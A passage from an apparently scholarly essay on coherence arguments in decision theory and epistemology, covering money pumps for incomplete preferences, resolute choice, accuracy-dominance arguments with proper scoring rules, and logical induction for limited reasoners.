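If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the egg for free. Gustafsson argues that she should avoid any branch that might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. At the fourth offer, she might reasonably accept or refuse. Accepting the third gets her the album, while refusing it could leave her with the album minus $1 and couldn't get her anything better than the album, so she would accept. At the second, her choice is then between the egg minus $2 and the album, and she might take either. Refusing the first could therefore leave her with the egg minus $2 and couldn't get her anything better than the egg minus $1, so she pays the $1.

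Thornley replies that she can escape with a policy of never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. Having refused to pay $1 for the egg, she won't pay $2, and having refused the album for free, she won't pay for it. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with the egg or the album without paying anything. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own choices, the policy never requires her to act against a preference.

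The policy violates separability because it lets options she no longer has affect what she does now. Gustafsson regards these as sunk costs, but that comparison seems to me too hasty. Concern for sunk costs is a mistake when it leads people to choose what they now like less, whereas Thornley's policy only settles choices that the agent's preferences leave open.

Thornley was writing about AI safety, where many authors had claimed that theorems show that any agent who does not maximize expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. He answers that none of the theorems they cite proves this. Savage's theorem does not mention dominated strategies, the Dutch book theorem constrains only credences, and the complete class theorem assumes complete preferences. Some readers objected that his definition of a coherence theorem should cover any result showing that an agent who avoids defeating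 herself has some orderly property, which would include the standard representation theorems. But the money pumps still have to show that a gap in preferences is self-defeating, and they need separability to do so.

Another reader proposed a money pump for someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a preferential gap between A and C. She might pick C over A, pay a penny to swap C for B, and pay another to swap B for A. But if she knows about these offers in advance, she can see that picking C leads to A minus two pence, so she will pick A at the start.

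### Giving up the ordering

Hammond's premises rule out preference gaps even when nobody is exploiting the person who has them. If she is offered the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album, she would accept the album or the egg plus a dollar, but not the plain egg. In a two-step version, she first decides whether to take the egg plus a dollar, and chooses between the egg and the album only if she declines. Both options are acceptable at the second node, so she may end up with the plain egg. Thornley's policy would stop her from taking it, but only by breaking Hammond's consistency condition, because she may take the egg when she faces only the second choice.

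The philosophers Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld would rather give up the ordering. On Levi's view, someone with an unresolved conflict between several ways of evaluating her options may choose any option that is best on at least one of them. If one way of valuing favours the egg and another the album, this rule gives the choices just described. Seidenfeld argued in 1988 that people who keep an ordering and drop independence become incoherent in sequences of choices, and that people who drop the ordering need not.

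In a chapter answering Hammond, Levi begins by distinguishing the extensive form of a decision, which is the tree, from its normal form, a single choice among complete plans. Hammond's consequentialism requires the two to agree. Someone can judge every option by its consequences and still deny that they must agree, arguing that at the first node she can choose only her next move. If she can't yet settle what she will do later, the plan "decline the dollar, then take the album" is not available to her.

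Hammond uses chess to answer the complaint that a single ordering is too crude for difficult decisions. Ernst Zermelo's theory implies that each player has an optimal strategy, although the game is too complicated for anyone to find it. Similarly, an ordering might exist over an immensely complicated set of consequences. Gustafsson adds that nobody has to store a ranking of every pair, because it is enough to have a way of working out each one, as a calculator does for sums.

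These replies deal with people who haven't compared their options, not with someone who has compared the egg and the album carefully and still finds neither better. For her, completeness comes only from the requirement that the norm always accept something. A commenter made a similar point about a forum summary of Hammond's theorem, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. The result shows at most that we can represent her behaviour as complete, but the question was whether she ought to have complete preferences when she deliberates.

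### Risks already borne

Hammond counts the economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen among the few critics who fully understood the theory. Both keep the ordering and reject independence, which is easy for one-off choices. The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* compares independence to Euclid's fifth postulate and points out that a person can rank lotteries and choose consistently without it. But in a decision tree, she also has to decide what to do at later nodes.

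Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, proposes that she should take account of the risks she has already borne. When the die lands on 3, she no longer faces the one-in-three chance of getting nothing, but that chance was part of the lottery she wanted. She should keep evaluating her options as parts of that whole lottery, and so toss the coin as planned. If she had never faced the die, she would still take the certain million. On this view, Hammond's consistency condition is false, because the two choices have different histories.

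The history might matter, for example, when a mother has one treat and two children. She may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. If her daughter wins the toss, the mother has no reason to toss again, although the choice ahead of her looks the same as before.

Hammond would redescribe the consequences to include anything in the past that ought to affect the choice. The daughter getting the treat after a fair toss is then a different consequence from her getting it because her mother simply picked her. He accepts that this can make consequentialism a tautology, and that it has content only once somebody has specified which consequences count, which is the question he would rather argue about.

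The redescription is persuasive for the mother, but the more history the consequences include, the less Hammond's theorem can prove. If the person with the die cares about the risk she has borne, then "$1 million after surviving the die" and "$1 million" are different consequences, and her choices no longer violate independence. Hammond's derivation also places the same consequences in many different trees, and no tree without a die can end in "$1 million after surviving the die". Gustafsson limits the redescriptions by treating two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. But the disagreement between Machina and Hammond is about whether reason requires indifference to risks already borne.

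### Keeping to the plan

McClennen's alternative is resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan and carrying it out because one has adopted it. A resolute person tosses the coin when the die lands on 3. She never pays the $1,000, so in every column of the table she does better than someone who foresees that she will change her mind and pays to prevent it. If we judge ways of choosing by their results, this counts strongly in McClennen's favour.

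Hammond replies that the agent at the decision node faces only the subtree ahead of her, and an earlier recommendation "really carries no force". If she cares about keeping her resolutions, then whether she kept them is one of the consequences. Gustafsson similarly holds that only her preferences among the options still open should guide her, so an abandoned plan gives her no reason to act.

McClennen's difficulty arises when the agent reaches the node. If she still prefers a certain million to the coin toss, resoluteness requires her to take the option she likes less, for the sake of a plan whose advantages over the alternatives are now past. If her preference has changed because she made the plan, she no longer acts against it, but she needs a reason for the change, which Machina tries to give. Thornley's policy is a much milder kind of resoluteness, since it requires her to take account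 of her earlier choices only when she has no preference among the options in front of her. Resolute choice is therefore easier to defend as an answer to the money pump for completeness than as an answer to the one for independence.

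## Coherence from accuracy

The arguments so far all judge credences by the choices that go with them. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, thinks this leaves out how well a belief represents the world. He agrees with Ramsey and Skyrms that a Dutch book reveals conflicting valuations, but the conflict is among preferences, and he doubts that anyone has shown what is wrong with the beliefs behind them. He argues instead that incoherent credences are needlessly inaccurate, because whenever credences break the probability axioms, some coherent credences are closer to the truth in every possible state. If he is right, Christensen's imaginary beings with beliefs but no preferences would still have a reason to be coherent.

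### Distance from the truth

Unlike a full belief, a credence of 0.80 in rain is neither right nor wrong. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A guess succeeds only if it is exactly right, but an estimate is better the closer it comes to the actual value. For example, 3.27 may be a sensible estimate of how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten turns at bat, although nobody can get 3.27 hits.

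A scoring rule measures how far such estimates lie from the truth. The meteorologist George Brier proposed the best-known one in 1950 for weather forecasts. The Brier score adds up the squared errors:

$$B(c,w)=\sum_i (w_i-c_i)^2 .$$

Here $c_i$ is the credence in claim i and $w_i$ is the claim's truth value in state w. A lower score is better.

De Finetti and Savage used squared errors in a game. A player gets a dollar for naming a number for each of several claims, then pays back a penalty once it is known which claims are true. In Joyce's example, the penalty in dollars is the average squared error, and the player names 0.6 for a claim and 0.2 for its negation. She pays back 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. With the coherent numbers 0.7 and 0.3, she would have paid back 9 cents or 49 cents. De Finetti proved that for any incoherent numbers, some coherent numbers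 have a smaller penalty whichever claims are true. Joyce dropped the money and treated the penalty as a measure of inaccuracy.

### The weather credences

Suppose a person's credences match the incoherent weather prices, 0.40 for rain, 0.30 for snow and 0.80 for "rain or snow". The nearest coherent credences are 0.433, 0.333 and 0.767.

| Tomorrow's weather | Brier score of her credences | Brier score of the nearest coherent ones | Improvement |
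|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.4900 | 0.4867 | 0.0033 |
| Snow | 0.6900 | 0.6867 | 0.0033 |
| Neither | 0.8900 | 0.8867 | 0.0033 |

The improvement is exactly 1/300 in each row, and Pythagoras's theorem explains why. In de Finetti's triangle of coherent credences, whose corners are the three states, the nearest point c* is the foot of the perpendicular from her credences c. A line from c* to any corner w runs along the triangle, so it meets the perpendicular at a right angle. Therefore

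$$\lVert w-c\rVert^2=\lVert w-c^*\rVert^2+\lVert c-c^*\rVert^2 .$$

The first two terms are the two Brier scores. The last term doesn't contain w, so it is the same whatever the weather. The two lists differ by 1/30 on each of three claims, which gives 3 × (1/30)², or 1/300.

Sometimes the perpendicular misses the triangle and the nearest coherent point lies on an edge. For credences of 0.50, 0.70 and 1, the nearest coherent ones are 0.40, 0.60 and 1. The improvement is 0.02 if it rains or snows, but 0.22 if it does neither, because the angle at $c^*$ for that corner is more than a right angle. The angle can never be less than a right angle, for the reason given in the proof of the Dutch book theorem, so the improvement is always at least $\lVert c-c^*\rVert^2$.

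### The same geometry, with and without a bookmaker

That proof had the person buy the package of tickets S = c − c*. We can compare her loss on the package with the accuracy she would gain by moving to c*:

$$\text{loss}=\lVert S\rVert^2-S\cdot(w-c^*),\qquad \text{gain in accuracy}=\lVert S\rVert^2-2\,S\cdot(w-c^*).$$

The product S·(w − c*) is never positive, so both quantities are at least $\lVert S\rVert^2$ in every state. For the weather credences the product is zero in all three states, so the two quantities are equal. The bookmaker's guaranteed profit on this package is 1/300, a thirtieth of the 0.10 he made with whole tickets.

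In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) treat avoiding sure loss and avoiding dominated scores as two concepts of coherence. They report a proof that the two are equivalent for a large class of scoring rules that includes the Brier score.

The Dutch book and accuracy arguments differ as justifications for coherence. An incoherent person's credences are inaccurate even if nobody trades with her and she never acts on them. However, the accuracy argument needs a defence of its measure of inaccuracy, whereas a bet's payout determines how much a bettor loses. Joyce points out that de Finetti could choose any penalty he liked, because someone who loves money wants to avoid every fine. But a person who cares about the truth has no reason to minimize a score unless it measures distance from the truth.

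### Proper scoring rules

Let s(1, x) be the penalty for a credence of x in a true claim and s(0, x) the penalty for the same credence in a false one. The rule is proper if, for every probability p, the expected penalty

$$p\,s(1,x)+(1-p)\,s(0,x)$$

is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. Many authors call such rules strictly proper. For squared error, the expected penalty equals (x − p)² + p(1 − p), which is plainly lowest at x = p.

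Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) illustrate the definition in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* with a forecaster whose credence is 0.60. Under squared error, she expects a penalty of 0.24 if she announces 0.60 and 0.2425 if she announces 0.65. Under absolute error, the distance between the announced credence and the truth value, she expects 0.48 for announcing 0.60 and 0.47 for 0.65. She would expect an even lower penalty for announcing 1, so absolute error is improper. The logarithmic rule is proper. Its penalty for announcing x is −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false.

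Predd and colleagues prove that de Finetti's result holds for every continuous proper rule, when the total penalty is the sum over claims:

- If credences are incoherent, some coherent credences have a lower penalty in every state.
- If credences are coherent, no other credences do at least as well in every state.

For the first half, they replace squared distance with a more general measure. Let φ(x) = −x s(1, x) − (1 − x) s(0, x), which is a strictly convex curve whenever s is proper. The divergence between w and c is the gap at w between this curve and its tangent at c, added up over the claims:

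$$d(w,c)=\sum_i\big[\varphi(w_i)-\varphi(c_i)-\varphi'(c_i)(w_i-c_i)\big].$$

The penalty in state w is d(w, c) plus an amount that doesn't depend on c. For squared error, φ(x) = x² − x, and d is the squared distance. If c* is now the coherent point that minimizes d(c*, c), then

$$d(w,c^*)\;\le\; d(w,c)-d(c^*,c)$$

in every state, which is Pythagoras's theorem in the form of an inequality. Rules with infinite penalties, such as the logarithmic one, need some extra steps.

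The second half follows directly from the definition. Suppose c is coherent, with weights π on the states. The π-weighted average penalty of any credences g is $\sum_i [c_i\,s(1,g_i)+(1-c_i)\,s(0,g_i)]$, which is lowest only when g = c. A rival that did at least as well as c in every state would have an average penalty at least as low, which is impossible. The proof works even if some states have zero weight. Coherent prices are less safe in that case, because they can lead a person to give away a ticket on a possible event that has zero weight.

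Joyce's 1998 theorem covered only the first half. Later work has weakened the assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), the strongest version no longer requires the total to be a sum over claims. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), Alexander Pruss looks for the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

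### Why not absolute error?

The choice of rule matters because, if we measure the weather credences by absolute error, moving to the nearest coherent point increases their error by 1/30 in every state. No other coherent credences dominate them either, because the absolute errors of any coherent list total 4 over the three states, while hers total 3.9. Credences of 0 in rain, 0 in snow and 1 in "rain or snow" have an absolute error of 1 in every state, which is even lower than the 4/3 for the coherent credences of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3.

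A defender of the argument therefore has to explain what is wrong with absolute error. Joyce's original defence used six axioms for measures of inaccuracy. One says that moving a single credence towards the truth always reduces inaccuracy. This rules out calibration as a measure, because calibration compares credences with the frequency of truths among claims that share a credence. If two of four claims are true, a credence of 1/2 in all four is perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1 in the two truths and 0.1 and 0 in the falsehoods are much closer to the truth but worse calibrated.

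Weak Convexity is the axiom that excludes absolute error as a measure of inaccuracy. If two different lists of credences are equally inaccurate, it requires the list halfway between them to be more accurate than either. Suppose one person has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two truths and another has 0.5 and 0.9. The midpoint is 0.7 and 0.7. By squared error the midpoint is more accurate (0.18 against 0.26), but by absolute error all three lists are equally inaccurate. Joyce defends the axiom by arguing that it would be absurd if raising one's confidence reduced accuracy and raising it again by the same amount restored it. This explains why the midpoint should be no worse, but not why it should be better. Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argues that two of the six axioms are implausible and that Joyce's vindication of probabilism fails without them.

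In 2009 Joyce offered a different defence, arguing that every coherent set of credences is the only rational response to some body of evidence. If an improper rule were correct, people with some of these sets of credences would expect others to be more accurate and so have reason to switch. For example, someone who knows that a fair three-way lottery will decide the weather ought to have credences of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3, but if absolute error were the right measure, she ought to switch to 0, 0 and 1.

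This is a good argument against absolute error, but it gives coherent credences a protection that it doesn't give incoherent ones. John Norton has complained that strict propriety unfairly favors coherent credences. Pruss considers an opponent of probabilism who already has a way to make decisions with inconsistent credences and so escapes all Dutch books. He thinks this opponent has three plausible replies to the accuracy arguments, and that those arguments give probabilism only some support. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, go further and deny that propriety can be a norm of epistemic decision theory.

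Ben Levinstein's defence, which builds on results by Mark Schervish, starts from the practical value of credences. A simple case shows how it works. Suppose someone with a credence of x in a claim gets a chance to buy a ticket on it at a random price t between 0 and 1, and buys if t is below x. If the claim is true, she misses a profit of 1 − t whenever t is above x, and if it is false, she loses t whenever t is below x. On average, compared with someone who knows the truth, she is worse off by

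$$\int_x^1(1-t)\,dt=\tfrac12(1-x)^2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\int_0^x t\,dt=\tfrac12x^2 .$$

These are half her squared errors. This gives the Brier score a natural meaning, so nobody has to accept it on intuition. But the defence depends on bets, which Joyce wanted to avoid.

### Which credences should she adopt?

Proper rules can disagree about which credences are better than hers. If it rains, the logarithmic rule gives the nearest coherent point in the table a penalty of 1.507, which is worse than the 1.496 for her own credences. Credences of about 0.439, 0.334 and 0.773 dominate hers under the logarithmic rule, but they have a worse Brier score than hers if it neither rains nor snows. No coherent credences dominate hers under both rules. Aaron Bronfman first raised this kind of difficulty. If several measures are legitimate, any particular change might be a mistake according to one of them,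 so perhaps she may keep her current credences.

Some philosophers reply by arguing for a single measure, as Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew did for the Brier score in 2010. In his 2016 book *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew instead defends a family of proper rules. Joyce's treatment of vagueness suggests another reply. He counts a claim about accuracy as a fact if it holds on every reasonable way of making the notion precise. On each of the two rules, some coherent credences are certain to be more accurate than hers. This is enough to show that she could do better, but not what she should change.

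The dominating credences may also fit her evidence badly. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine a coin with a known 0.7 chance of heads. Someone has a credence of 0.7 in heads, as she should, and 0.6 in tails. Lowering the 0.6 to 0.3 would make her credences coherent, but the new credences wouldn't dominate the old ones, because they would be less accurate if the coin landed tails. As long as she keeps 0.7 for heads, any change to her credence in tails makes her more accurate on one outcome and less accurate on the other. So every set of credences that dominates hers disagrees with the known chance of heads.

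The reply that 0.6 never fitted the evidence, since a 0.7 chance of heads means a 0.3 chance of tails, assumes that support for the two claims must add up to 1. A critic of probabilism will dispute that. In *Accuracy and Evidence*, Pettigrew (2013) considers four ways to make fitting the evidence a second goal. One treats evidence as a side constraint on which credences a person may have. Credences of 0.7 and 0.6 could then be permissible, because the constraint would exclude every pair that dominates them.

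Another approach brings chance into the measurement of accuracy. If the chance of heads is 0.7, the expected Brier score is 0.42 for credences of 0.7 and 0.3, 0.465 for the nearest coherent pair (0.55 and 0.45), and 0.51 for the original pair, so the sensible repair now scores best. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, this relies on a further norm, that we should reject an option when another has a better expected outcome under every possible chance function. Giving chances that authority still needs to be justified. Lewis, Fallis and Fitelson (2024), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology and Scientific Progress*, doubt that accuracy is the only epistemic value, because they think it cannot account for scientific progress.

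### Which states, and how many claims?

The accuracy argument, like the Dutch book argument, has trouble justifying its list of states. Suppose we add an impossible state in which "rain or snow" is true but "rain" and "snow" are both false. The original weather credences then fit a distribution that gives this state a weight of 0.10, and no other credences dominate them. Logic excludes the extra state, but Dethier argues that a concern for truth alone cannot explain why logic should decide which states count. It is just as metaphysically impossible for Hesperus not to be Phosphorus. If we exclude every state that could never be true, reason will also require certainty that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

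Total Brier scores stop being useful when there are infinitely many claims. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each claim has an infinite score, and so do many people with quite different credences. Sean Walsh extended the score to countable sets of claims and recovered the dominance result for them. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, a preprint that went online in December 2025, proposes "contextualizing" as a general strategy for extending finite accuracy arguments to infinite sets.

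### One false belief for many true ones

If accuracy is a goal, a person might pursue it by making one belief less accurate to improve others. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, develops an example from Roderick Firth. An atheist scientist can get a research grant only by sincerely believing in God, and the grant would let her gain many true beliefs and correct many false ones. Almost nobody thinks this makes it epistemically rational for her to believe in God. Berker concludes that a belief's effect on the accuracy of other beliefs is never relevant to whether it is justified. He calls this the separateness of propositions, by analogy with the complaint that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons.

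The dominance argument itself adds up accuracy across claims. If it neither rains nor snows, moving to the nearest coherent point makes the credences in rain and snow less accurate, but the improved credence in "rain or snow" makes up for both losses. Any change to a credence between 0 and 1 makes that credence less accurate either if the claim is true or if it is false, so the argument can't avoid such trade-offs. But this trade-off is much weaker than the scientist's, because the person changes logically connected credences together, and none of them causes her to acquire others.

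That suggests ignoring causal effects altogether. Berker asks why someone who thinks accuracy is worth promoting should ignore one way of promoting it, and he finds no answer in the theory. Another option is to count only the accuracy of a person's present beliefs, which handles the scientist's case because her rewards come later.

A case from Hilary Greaves, quoted in Schwarz's *Belief downloaders and epistemic bribes*, avoids this second reply. Emily sees a child playing in front of her, and more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child before her is 0, they will all come out to play. If it is 1, a die roll gives them an even chance of coming out. With ten children in the summerhouse, credence 1 in the child before her leaves her with a credence of 0.5 about each of the others, and a Brier score of 10 × 0.25, or 2.5. If she instead has credence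 0 in the child before her and is certain that the ten will come out, her score is only 1. She has all eleven credences at the same time. Schwarz questions Greaves's assumption that Emily could maximize her accuracy this way.

Emily's credences affect which state is actual, whereas the dominance theorem compares credences with the state held fixed. This dependence can also favour incoherence. Suppose a mind reader controls whether X is true. He makes X true if a person's credences are 0.8 in X and 0.1 in its negation. If she has any other credences, he makes X false when her credence in X is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 score better than the incoherent pair by 0.005 in each state. But if she adopts them, the mind reader makes X false, and her score worsens from 0.05 to 1.445.

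Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the incoherent pair is the only rational choice in that case, and restrict the argument for probabilism to cases where credences don't influence the facts. The restriction is small in practice, since tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on anyone's credences. But if influence counts in favour of incoherence here, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also count in favour of Emily's denial.

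Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend the accuracy programme by distinguishing beliefs, which are supposed to fit the world, from actions, which are meant to make the world fit our aims. So we should evaluate Emily's credences against each state without crediting her for changing it. There is a child in front of her in every state, and denying this always adds 1 to her score. On this view, she should believe what she sees, and the person facing the mind reader should be coherent even though she will end up less accurate. Kurt Sylvan similarly holds that accuracy is a value to respect rather than promote. Both views preserve the dominance argument, but someone who accepts either one can no longer say that we should be coherent simply because coherence gets us closer to the truth.

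## Logical induction: no exploitation in place of no sure loss

Every argument so far relies on testing credences against a list of possible states. Such a list is easy to write for tomorrow's weather, but in mathematics, writing it requires already knowing the answers. Logical induction is a theory of credences for reasoners who cannot write the list. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They keep the idea that nobody should be able to profit from a reasoner's prices, but they limit the computing power of the people trying and forbid only profits that could grow without bound.

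### As sure as of 1 + 1 = 2

Someone who has never looked up the 87,653rd digit of π might reasonably have a credence of 0.10 that it is a 7, because there are ten digits and she has no reason to favour any of them.

If the digit is a 7, the claim is true in every possible state, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. By the probability axioms, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. She must therefore be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, her credence must be 0. A credence of 0.10 is incoherent in both cases.

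The Dutch book needs only one ticket. If the digit is a 7, the bookmaker buys the ticket from her for 0.10 and she loses 0.90. If it isn't, he sells her the ticket and she loses 0.10. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) repeats Ellery Eells's 1990 objection that this makes the classical condition implausibly strong. To make a book, the bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that she doesn't. In the rain-and-snow example he used only what she could easily see for herself, but here he has something much closer to inside information.

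She could find this out by thinking, which she couldn't do with ordinary inside information. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with a computer whose program we know. We might be unsure of its output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input, and we can't work out how the coin landed by thinking. Or we might know the input and be unsure of the output because we haven't worked through the program. We can use Bayes' theorem to learn from seeing the coin, but not from working through the program, because a coherent person would already have known the result.

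One reply is to weaken the axioms by applying normalization only to the tautologies of propositional logic, which don't include the claim about π. If we also count two claims as incompatible only when propositional logic rules out both being true, the axioms allow a credence of 0.10. But they also allow a credence of 0.99 that the digit is a 7 and 0.99 that it is a 3. The weaker axioms no longer require the impossible, but they put almost no constraints on credences about mathematics.

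### How hard it is to check

Coherence is demanding even in propositional logic. Suppose there are three switches, A, B and C, each on or off, and someone will pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 if A and B are in different positions, and the same for B and C and for A and C. Any two of these prices are coherent, but all three together are not, because at most two of the pairs can differ. A bookmaker who sells her all three tickets receives 2.10 and pays out at most 2.

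So checking prices in pairs isn't enough. The linear program described earlier finds a book whenever one exists, but it needs a column for every state. Each new switch doubles the number of states, so a hundred switches have about 10³⁰ states.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied whether there is a way around this. In their problem each claim is a clause, meaning several simple claims or their negations joined by "or", and each clause has a stated probability. The question is whether any distribution fits all these probabilities. If they all equal 1, a distribution fits exactly when some state makes all the clauses true. Deciding whether such a state exists is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem nobody knows how to solve quickly in general. Checking coherence is therefore at least as hard. It remains hard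 even when each clause has only two parts, although ordinary satisfiability is then easy.

In arithmetic, no computer program can give a coherent price to every sentence, however long it runs. Such a program would give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one, so we could separate the two kinds by checking whether the price was above one half. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if arithmetic is consistent.

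### Earlier proposals

I. J. Good, a British statistician, recognized the problem in 1950 and proposed a weaker kind of coherence for limited reasoners. In 1967, Ian Hacking made a more specific proposal, which applied the probability axioms only to the logical facts that a person knows. She may be more confident of A than of B until she proves that A implies B, and then she has to correct this. Under this proposal, a bookmaker can't use an implication she has never recognized against her, and she may have a credence of 0.10 in the claim about π until she works out the digit.

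This restriction is sensible, but it gives no guidance on what to believe before the proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to become more confident in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Nobody had proved that the bound implies the conjecture, so Hacking's rule doesn't settle whether they should have become more confident, or by how much.

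Daniel Garber came to the problem from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way that Newton's theory couldn't explain. When Einstein's general relativity explained the shift, they counted the shift as strong evidence for the theory. But conditionalizing on evidence changes nothing if someone is already certain of it. Garber suggested in 1983 that people had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the shift. He treated this implication as a separate claim with its own credence, which could be below 1 before anyone did the calculation. His reasoner still has to know every truth of propositional logic. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with finding flaws in Garber's arguments and in Hacking's solution.

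In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what it means for credences to be coherent when claims may contain "every" and "some". His definition gives limited reasoners a standard to approach as they think for longer. He also proposed that a reasoner's credence in a universal claim should approach 1 as the reasoner sees more of its instances, up to all of them. No computable method can meet this requirement and also become coherent in the limit, so Garrabrant and his co-authors kept coherence and gave up the requirement.

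### Prices, proofs and worlds

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who fills in a spreadsheet. Each row stands for a sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and each column stands for a day. The entry $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$ is the reasoner's credence in the sentence φ on day n. It is also the price at which anyone may buy or sell tickets on φ, which Garrabrant and colleagues call shares. A computer program must be able to produce the entries.

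The reasoner has to write its prices down because what it believes can differ from what it could work out. Most people see at once that 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a much longer sum. The spreadsheet records what the reasoner believes before it does that kind of work.

Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day n it has produced a finite list $D_n$ of sentences, and it never removes a sentence from the list. For instance, $D_n$ might contain every sentence that has a proof of at most n characters in Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

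A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. A world is plausible on day n if it makes everything in $D_n$ true and respects the meanings of "not", "and" and "or". This is a low standard, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and a 3 remains plausible until the proofs exclude it. Plausible worlds replace the columns of the Dutch book theorem's table, and new proofs rule some of them out.

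### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares. Each day it orders shares in finitely many sentences, based on the prices up to and including that day's, with negative numbers for sales. It is efficiently computable if a program can write out the rule for day n's order in time polynomial in n, such as n² steps but not 2ⁿ. The size of an order must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. Without this condition, suitable prices might not exist.

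Let $T_i[\phi]$ be the number of shares in φ that the trader buys on day i. By day n, its total gain in a world W is

$$\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{\phi} T_i[\phi]\,\big(\mathbb{W}(\phi)-\mathbb{P}_i(\phi)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{W}(\phi)$ is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. This is the formula for the bookmaker's gain in a Dutch book, added up over the days. Now collect the values of this sum for every day n and every world that is plausible on that day. The trader exploits the prices if these values never fall below some fixed number but have no upper limit.

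Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof appears on day t, the shares are worthless in some plausible world, so the trader could lose 0.50 on each share, but never more than 0.50t in total. After that, every share is worth 1 in every plausible world, and the trader is 0.50n ahead by day n. The trader exploits the prices because its possible losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit.

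A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove or refute. Suppose φ is such a sentence, with a price of 0.20, and its negation has a price of 0.30. Ten shares of each cost 5 in total. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the shares are worth 10. A trader who keeps buying both at these prices gains 5 each time.

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits a sequence of prices. A sequence that meets this criterion is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any process of proving theorems, a computer program can produce a logical inductor.

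### A trader who need not understand the question

Suppose φ is priced at 0.40 and its double negation, "not not φ", at 0.50. One of the traders that Garrabrant and colleagues describe always buys and sells a number of shares equal to the gap between the two prices, here 0.10. It buys 0.1 of a share in φ for 0.04 and sells 0.1 of a share in "not not φ" for 0.05, which leaves it with 0.01 in cash.

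The shares then cancel out, because the two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world. So the trader gains 0.01 without risk on each day that the gap lasts. If the gap never closes, these gains grow without limit, and the trader exploits the prices. This strategy requires no estimate of φ's probability and no information about what φ means.

Suppose instead that the gap shrinks, so that "not not φ" costs 1/n more than φ on day n. The trader now gains only 1/n² a day, and these gains never add up to more than 1.65, so it doesn't exploit the prices. But another trader could buy one whole share in φ and sell one in "not not φ" every day. It gains 1/n a day, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The prices therefore fail the criterion, which requires them to withstand every efficient trader. However, this second trader needs more than 12,000 days to gain 10, and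 the definition doesn't require exploitation to be any faster.

### The two conditions compared

| | Classical condition | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who might profit | A bookmaker who makes one finite set of bets | Any efficient trader, dealing day after day |
| What he or it can compute | Every logical relation among the claims | Whatever takes polynomial time |
| Which states count | All and only the logically possible ones | Every world that the proofs so far allow |
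| What is forbidden | Any gain, however small, that occurs in every state | Possible gains without bound, with bounded possible losses |
| Is one guaranteed loss forbidden? | Yes | No |
| When must the prices be coherent? | At once | In the limit |

The new condition allows bad prices on any finite number of days. Suppose we set all of a logical inductor's prices to 0 on day 23. Anyone can then get a share in φ and a share in "not φ" for nothing, and one of them must be worth 1. But Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the altered sequence is still a logical inductor. Any given trader orders only a finite number of shares on day 23, so that day's profit is finite, and the criterion forbids only unbounded gains.

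A logical inductor's prices for arithmetical sentences are classically incoherent every day, because a program computes them and no program can give a coherent price to every arithmetical sentence. A bookmaker who knew all of mathematics could therefore make a Dutch book against the inductor on any day.

A trader with limited computing power can still bet correctly on a single hard claim. Suppose digit number 10¹⁰⁰ of π is a 7 and the reasoner prices that claim at 0.10. A trader that buys a share every day needs almost no computation, and this trader exists whether or not anyone knows that its bet is right. So the price can't stay at 0.10 forever, but it may stay there until the proof arrives and for any finite time afterwards.

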